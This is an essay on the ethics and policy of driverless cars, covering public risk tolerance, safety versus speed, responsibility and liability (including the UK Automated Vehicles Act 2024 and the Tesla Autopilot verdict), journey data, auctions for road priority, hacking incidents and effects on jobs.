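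The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* presents the same dilemma. Calculations support admitting the vehicles as soon as they are safer than the average driver, but they would still have many accidents, and media coverage of those accidents could destroy people's trust. Most drivers also think they are better than average, so "safer than average" may not sound like an improvement to them.

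Something like a backlash has already happened twice. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and close the programmes involved. One was Uber's fatal crash in Arizona. In the other, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. But these crashes did not stop the technology as a whole. Waymo drove fewer than 100,000 driverless miles in 2020 and about 39 million in 2024. It is also unclear whether closing Cruise led to more deaths, since Teoh and colleagues lacked the mileage data to calculate its crash rate.

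Liu, Yang and Xu (2018), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Half of them judged various levels of risk from human drivers, and the other half judged the same levels from self-driving vehicles. Their answers implied that they wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human drivers, which would mean 75 to 80 per cent fewer deaths. Waymo's record on injuries would now roughly meet that standard.

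The risk that half of the survey's respondents would accept from self-driving vehicles was 350 times lower than the actual worldwide risk of dying in traffic. If they wanted these vehicles to be only four or five times as safe as human drivers, the risk they accepted from human drivers must also have been 70 to 90 times lower than the actual one. They were therefore rejecting a level of risk that they put up with every day in ordinary traffic. Such answers are a poor guide to what the public will tolerate once a service is running, and a convenience sample from one city in 2018 is weak evidence about other countries now.

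Bing Huang, Caspar Chorus and Sander van Cranenburgh have studied how people weigh deaths caused by self-driving cars differently from those caused by human drivers. According to TU Delft's summary, they link part of the difference to a reference-level effect, in which people judge an outcome against the level they are used to. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of American state highway safety offices (GHSA), regards the difference as a double standard. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, he complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. His complaint is fair with regard to total deaths, but extra caution is sensible because a fault in one car's software may be present in every car of the fleet.

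### Safety and speed

Nearly any vehicle would be safe if it drove slowly enough. A writer on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog considers very low speed limits as a solution to crash dilemmas and notes that driverless cars would remove one obstacle, the difficulty of enforcing the limits. The other obstacle is that people value getting around efficiently.

The conflict is easy to calculate. If we ignore the time a car needs to react, its highest safe speed is

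*v* = √(2*ad*)

where *a* is how hard it brakes and *d* is how far ahead it can see a clear road. Suppose a parked bus hides everything more than 10 metres ahead. With emergency braking at 8 m/s², the car can pass at about 46 km/h and still stop for a child who runs out. If it has to stop gently, at the 2 m/s² or so that Lie and colleagues consider comfortable, it must slow to about 23 km/h.

The 1968 Vienna Convention on road traffic requires drivers to be able to stop for any foreseeable obstruction. People often ignore this rule, for instance when they pass a bus or drive in fog. Lie and colleagues expect automated vehicles to obey it and so travel more slowly than surrounding traffic. If the public wants no crashes at all, it will have to accept slower journeys than under Vision Zero, which accepts collisions that people survive without lasting harm. A Swedish exercise in 2011 took 30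 km/h as a safe speed for hitting a pedestrian, so a car could travel at 40 km/h if it could slow by 10 km/h before the impact.

Slower vehicles do not always make traffic as a whole safer. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* raises the objection that an extremely cautious car may tempt other drivers into risky overtaking, and that its owner may switch the self-driving system off. Passengers who find a driverless taxi too slow may also go back to driving themselves.

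### Relying on the brakes

Hansson and colleagues fear that people will step out in front of self-driving cars because they trust the fast braking. At 50 km/h, a human driver who takes a second to react travels about 14 metres before braking and another 12 before stopping. A computer can eliminate most of the first 14 metres by reacting faster, but it still needs the other 12 to stop. A pedestrian who learns to leave a gap of 15 metres instead of 30 therefore gives up nearly all the extra safety, and is in danger if the road is wet or the car turns out to have a human driver.

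Others welcome the same change in behaviour. One author wonders in a World Economic Forum essay (2018) whether towns will still need pedestrian crossings, since self-driving cars could make it safe to cross anywhere.

Waymo's latest figures are some evidence against the worry that pedestrians will become careless enough around self-driving cars to cancel the safety benefit. Its cars had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and this result already includes the effect of any extra risks that people take around them. But most cars in these cities still have human drivers, so stepping into the road is still dangerous, and people may take more risks when most cars brake for them. Waymo's figures would also leave out crashes in which a pedestrian who has got used to driverless cars steps out in front of an ordinary one.

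### Children travelling alone

The warning about seatbelts has become more pressing because Waymo now lets 13- to 17-year-olds ride alone in Phoenix and, since September 2026, in Nashville. A parent or guardian has to link the teenager's account to their own. In its announcement, Waymo mentions specially trained support agents and says parents can follow the trip, but it doesn't mention seatbelts. One teenager who tried the service liked being alone in the car because he could play his music as loud as he wanted. That is harmless, but riding alone also means that no adult is there to tell him to buckle up.

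Unbelted passengers are a particularly serious problem for Vision Zero, because its planners work out safe speeds partly from how well cars protect the people inside, and they assume that everyone inside is wearing a seat belt. A car could be designed not to move until all the belts are fastened, but a child could still undo one during the trip.

Safe Kids Worldwide, a charity that works to prevent injuries to children, suggests that parents may see a driverless car as safer than a taxi, in which the child would be alone with an adult stranger. But a belt is not enough for a small child, and somebody has to fit the child into the right seat. The charity raises the possibility of restraints that communicate with the car. Waymo avoids this problem for now because it has a minimum age of 13. It could find out and publish whether teenagers wear their belts less often in driverless taxis than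 in a parent's car.

### Conflict over driverless cars

Hansson, Belin and Lundgren warn that strong opinions for and against driverless cars may lead to severe social conflict. In late 2025, crashes that killed animals in San Francisco set off local protests. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that a city supervisor, Jackie Fielder, then urged California's lawmakers to let residents vote on whether driverless cars may operate in their communities. In 2026, federal investigators opened an inquiry after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

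None of this amounts to severe conflict, and Waymo has kept growing. It opened to the general public in Dallas and Houston in August 2026 and plans to start in London, Munich and Singapore. The protests do fit the worry about low tolerance, since they followed individual incidents while the overall injury figures were very good.

The vehicles also have supporters who would lose a lot without them. In Waymo's announcements, the National Federation of the Blind of Texas and the Epilepsy Foundation Texas welcome a service that lets their members travel without depending on a driver. Fielder's proposal would give residents a say over a risk that a company imposes on them, which should appeal to anyone who shares Hansson's view of risk, but it would also let a majority who can drive take the service away from people who cannot.

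## Who is responsible, and who controls the vehicle

In *The Vision Zero Handbook*, Hansson distinguishes two kinds of responsibility using the example of a speeding driver who runs over a child crossing the road on the way to school. The driver has blame responsibility, which means she deserves the blame. But blaming her does not protect other children. That requires traffic lights, speed bumps or an underpass, which only the authorities can build. They have task responsibility, the responsibility to do or achieve something.

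The person responsible for a task is often also to blame if it isn't done. Someone who promises to water a neighbour's garden and forgets is to blame for the dead plants. At the school crossing, however, the task and the blame fall to different people. Hansson thinks that people have been so preoccupied with the mistakes of individual road users that they have not considered measures that would save lives.

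He also denies that giving the authorities more responsibility necessarily leaves the driver with less. Suppose two motorists speed into a crossroads and collide, and the crash would have happened even if only one of them had been speeding. Neither is any less to blame because the other was speeding too. Responsibility for tasks can work the same way, since drivers still have to take care after a government has made the road safer. Vision Zero can therefore give system designers the ultimate responsibility for safety without excusing drunk drivers.

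So far, the designers' responsibility has been largely informal. Hansson contrasts this with workplaces, where most legal systems can penalise an employer for dangerous conditions. Since at least the 1970s, researchers on forklift accidents have looked for better designs rather than someone to blame. Writers on road safety, however, still commonly attribute about 90 per cent of accidents to human failure.

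Hansson objects that every crash has many causal factors and that none of them is objectively "the cause". A drunk driver's crash also depends on a decision to build the car without an alcohol lock. He has asked audiences about an imaginary chainsaw that can run too fast for anyone to control. It has a gauge that shows the legal limit, but hundreds of people die each year because users exceed it. Nobody he has asked blames the users, yet people do blame drivers who speed in cars built to go far too fast. If he is right, the 90 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many crashes driverless cars could prevent. It partly reflects a habit of looking at the driver first, and driverless cars can also make mistakes.

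### When there is no driver to blame

Hansson, Belin and Lundgren consider whether people would blame the car, its passengers, someone else or nobody if a driverless taxi hit a child. They think people are unlikely to blame the software, because it carries out human orders within limits that its designers have set. Passengers are hard to blame because they may be asleep. People accept that nobody is to blame for a hurricane, but when an automated train crashes they look for a human failing. The remaining candidates are the designers and owners of the vehicles, the roads and the communication systems.

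Most of this is a prediction about whom people will blame, and they could be wrong to do so. It is easier to say what each party would have to do:

| Party | Task after the crash | When blame would be fair |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find any fault and correct it in every car | It knew about the fault or tested carelessly |
| Taxi operator | Report the crash fully and restrict the service if necessary | It hid facts or neglected maintenance |
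| Road authority | Slow the traffic or separate it from the children | It ignored warnings about the crossing |
| Passenger | Say what she saw | She interfered with the car |

A company that both develops the driving system and runs the taxis has the first two tasks. Unlike a convicted driver, it can also correct the same mistake in thousands of cars. The road authority's task stays the same, since most cars passing the school will still have human drivers.

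The public may assign responsibility differently. *Not in Control, but Liable?* compared the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. In each case the vehicle caused the same injury to a pedestrian, and the person had no direct control over it. Participants still held the users of the driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. They expected these users to foresee what using such a car might lead to, though they did not think the users had more control over the driving. The result held in China and South Korea, even when the user was not in the car.

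### The retribution gap

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that robots will sometimes cause harm for which people want to blame someone but nobody deserves the blame. He calls this a retribution gap. People look for a wrongdoer to punish when someone is harmed, and he cites experiments suggesting that they punish according to what they think the wrongdoer deserves. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm. But a robot lacks the mental capacities to be culpable. Its makers are culpable only if they intended the harm, or were reckless or grossly negligent, and a system that learns may do things they could not reasonably have expected. Large teams also build these systems, so each person bears little of any blame that remains.

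He distinguishes this from a gap in compensation, which he thinks governments can fill. Strict liability would make a company pay whether or not it was at fault, and a public insurance fund could also pay the victims, but neither would give people someone to punish.

Danaher worries that people's unsatisfied desire to punish will lead them to punish a scapegoat, even if nobody deserves punishment. He accepts that in such a case a retributivist, who thinks wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, has no unpunished wrongdoer to worry about.

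The aftermath of Uber's fatal crash in Arizona gives this some support. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company but charged the test driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was not simply a scapegoat, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had designed a system that depended on one person staying alert while the car did nearly everything. Under Vision Zero, designers should avoid relying on such constant attention.

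In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), Nyholm thinks Danaher and others exaggerate how independently such machines act. He compares a self-driving car to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, but the adult started the robbery, supervises it and would step in if necessary, so the adult is responsible. Similarly, a self-driving car drives to a destination a passenger chose, under rules engineers wrote and can change. To find the responsible people, Nyholm would ask who can stop the car, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is best placed to monitor it, and who broadly understands how it works. He also considers ownership and people's roles.

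For a driverless taxi, the answer to nearly all these questions is the company. Nyholm adds that unpredictability alone is no excuse, since someone who chooses to use a dangerous machine that behaves at random is responsible for the damage. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that machine learning automatically clears the makers. It is a weaker reply to Danaher. Using a machine one knows to be dangerous is reckless, but a company may have tested its cars thoroughly and have good evidence that they are safer than human drivers. If one of those cars then kills somebody in a way no one foresaw, we can use Nyholm's questions to identify who must answer for the car, but not to show that any of these people deserves prison.

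Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects both the pessimists who would halt such technology and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of technology. People can demand an explanation, an apology and a safer design from a company even when no employee has committed a crime. Whether that is enough depends on what blame is for. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace much of the disagreement to an older one about how much the reactive attitudes matter, meaning attitudes such as resentment and gratitude with which people respond to each other's conduct. If responsibility depends largely on how people respond to each other, those responses can adapt to driverless cars, but changing them will not make an innocent engineer guilty if responsibility depends on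 what that engineer knew and controlled.

Hansson and colleagues cite Danaher and Tigard. Hansson's distinction makes the responsibility gap less alarming, because the tasks of compensating the family and preventing another crash remain even if nobody deserves punishment. Danaher later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that such gaps are sometimes welcome.

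### Who pays, and who can be prosecuted

When a car only assists the driver, the law usually holds the driver responsible. *Which judicial and ethical issues are involved in self-driving vehicles?*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, explains that drivers of partly self-driving cars must keep their hands on the wheel and are always responsible for safety. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) doubt that drivers can remain responsible once cars drive themselves. According to Nyholm, they think crashes will be so rare that users can't fairly be expected to stay attentive enough to prevent them. They also think it unfair to single out the owner whose car hits someone, since every other owner took the same risk and was luckier. They propose that all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. If a million cars injured 100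 people a year and each victim needed £100,000 in compensation, each owner would pay £10 a year.

They do not want to put the burden on manufacturers, because that might discourage the companies from developing the cars. Volvo has nevertheless promised to accept all liability when its cars are in autonomous mode. Lancaster University's *Who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone?* suggests that such liability could make the cars much safer, since companies that expect to pay for mistakes will work harder to avoid them.

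If every manufacturer made Volvo's promise to pay, many victims would avoid a long argument about whom to sue, but policy would still have questions to settle. Someone must establish whether the car was in autonomous mode, which is hard if it handed control back two seconds before the crash. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise or go bankrupt. When two makes of car collide, Hansson expects disputes among the manufacturers, their subcontractors, the road authority and whoever runs the communication system. Most importantly, a promise to pay does not oblige anyone to correct the fault.

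Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with several of these problems by requiring a company to take responsibility, before any crash happens, for how each authorised vehicle drives. Regulators can penalise the company or withdraw the authorisation. Euronews had earlier reported a law commission's recommendation that carmakers, not users, should be responsible for driverless cars. Under the Act, a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the car's driving while the system is on, but must take over when it issues a valid request. If nobody on board has that role, a licensed operator oversees the journey. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. The government has been aiming to bring the full 2024 scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the courts have yet to test it.

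The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This narrows Danaher's gap without punishing engineers for what they could not foresee, because hiding a known danger is a deliberate act. Such deception has already occurred in the United States, where Cruise admitted in 2024 to giving federal investigators a false report about the crash in which its driverless car dragged a pedestrian, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

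The best-known recent verdict concerned Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. In Florida in 2019, a man using Autopilot looked down for a phone he had dropped, and his car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend were standing beside it. She was killed and he was badly injured. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. Nyholm notes that the company had argued similarly after a fatal crash in 2016, insisting that the customer was "always in control and responsible". In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla.

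The jury used those percentages to divide compensation, not responsibility itself, which Hansson says is not a fixed pie. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, a fixed sum, so a larger share for one party meant a smaller share for the other. Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages for its own conduct, and the driver's guilt did not reduce that amount. The verdict shows that a company can be liable even when a driver neglects a duty to watch the road, but it does not settle who is liable for a driverless taxi, where no one on board has that duty.

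### Data about journeys

A driver also decides where to go, which route to take and when to let others pass. Once a company's software makes these decisions, the company gains some control over them.

Hansson and colleagues warn that advertisers and political campaigns could use data about routes and destinations. A driverless taxi service needs its passenger's destination and can usually identify her. From repeated trips to a clinic, a church or a political meeting, the service could infer a good deal about her health and beliefs, and use this to choose what to show her on the screen in the car. It could also suggest a stop at a shop that pays for the suggestion, or take a route past it.

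A passenger cannot hide her destination from the self-driving car that takes her there, and the car, unlike a phone, also chooses the route. Phones already reveal a lot of the same information, but she can leave hers at home or turn off its location services.

Carmakers have already sold such data from ordinary cars. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting and selling precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles without properly informing the owners or getting their consent. The settlement bars the company from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. The case concerned data that could affect insurance prices, so it is evidence that companies will sell records of journeys, but not that they will use them for political persuasion.

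### Paying to go first

Connected self-driving cars could bid against each other for priority at every junction, which human drivers could hardly do. The bidding could take a fraction of a second, and the cars would then obey the result. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who has developed the argument with Mark Howard, expects commercial pressure towards such a system. Monash University's *Giving way to the wealthy* reports his warning that online auctions could decide who crosses first, and that operators could reserve faster routes for customers who pay more. He accepts that pricing could use scarce road space more efficiently. He argues, however, that everyone now has the same rights on the road, whatever car they drive, and that the rich could buy their way out of this equality.

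Suppose a nurse who is late for work bids 50p to cross first, and a rich man on his way to lunch bids £2. The auction lets him go first, though a minute may matter much more to her, since people's bids depend on their wealth as well as their urgency.

Atlas of Science's *Engineering social justice into self-driving vehicles?* describes an alternative in which everyone starts with the same number of credits, which money cannot buy. A passenger spends credits when she gives a trip high priority and earns them when she accepts a low one. The nurse can then outbid the rich man if she has saved enough. The proposal is fairer than an auction, but it gives equal credits to people with unequal needs. Someone who lives far from work and crosses forty junctions a day will run out sooner than someone who crosses five. People might also trade credits privately, which would let money buy priority again.

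The strongest objection to Sparrow's argument is that road charges can help people who are not rich. Since January 2025, New York has charged most cars $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan during the day, and the money goes to public transport, which many poorer people use. Cities could also spend the income from self-driving cars on public transport. But everyone who pays New York's charge drives under the same rules, while an auction for right of way lets one person get through sooner by making another wait. A city could therefore accept a congestion charge and still refuse to sell right of way at junctions.

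### Hacking and attacks

Anyone who takes control of a car's software may be able to steer it. If a whole fleet has the same weakness, one successful attack could affect thousands of vehicles. In 2022, hackers sent dozens of Yandex taxis to one address in Moscow and caused a traffic jam. *Ethical Dilemmas and Privacy Issues in Emerging Technologies* lists this among recent cyber-attacks on autonomous vehicles, but the taxis had human drivers, so the attack shows the weakness of a central booking system rather than of self-driving cars.

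A prank in San Francisco in 2025 had a similar effect on driverless cars without any hacking. About fifty people ordered Waymo taxis to the same dead-end street at once, and the company stopped serving the area until the next morning. That December, a large power cut knocked out traffic lights across the city, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up other traffic. The cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and the number of requests caused delays. The power cut was not an attack, but it makes the joint article's warning that criminals could disrupt a country's road system more believable, because it shows that a single failure can stop many cars at once.

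Hansson, Belin and Lundgren also fear that criminals will use driverless vehicles to deliver bombs, since an attacker would avoid the danger of being present. However, attackers can already leave a bomb in a parked car, and a commercial driverless taxi carries cameras, records its route and normally requires an account with a means of payment. A taxi is therefore a poor choice for anyone who wants to escape detection, but these records would not deter someone who does not care about being caught or who has stolen a private vehicle. Passengers cannot take on security either, so companies and regulators are responsible for it.

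### Jobs, health and the environment

People who drive for a living could lose their jobs to self-driving vehicles. Ryan (2019), in *The Future of Transportation*, a study that looked ahead to 2025, reports this fear, along with the fear that the vehicles' convenience will increase driving and therefore pollution. He also thinks they could raise productivity and reduce environmental damage. Whether pollution rises or falls depends on how much people travel. If each kilometre caused 20 per cent less pollution but people travelled 30 per cent further, total pollution would rise by 4 per cent. Electric cars avoid exhaust fumes, but their tyres still shed particles, and a driverless taxi also covers some distance empty between customers. Health could suffer if cheap rides replaced walking and cycling, though people who cannot drive might find it easier to reach a doctor. A driverless service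 still needs cleaners, mechanics and remote staff, but it can cut costs only if it needs fewer paid hours per trip than a taxi with a driver. A city that allows such a service can require the company to help pay for retraining, but the drivers may not want the new jobs or live near them.
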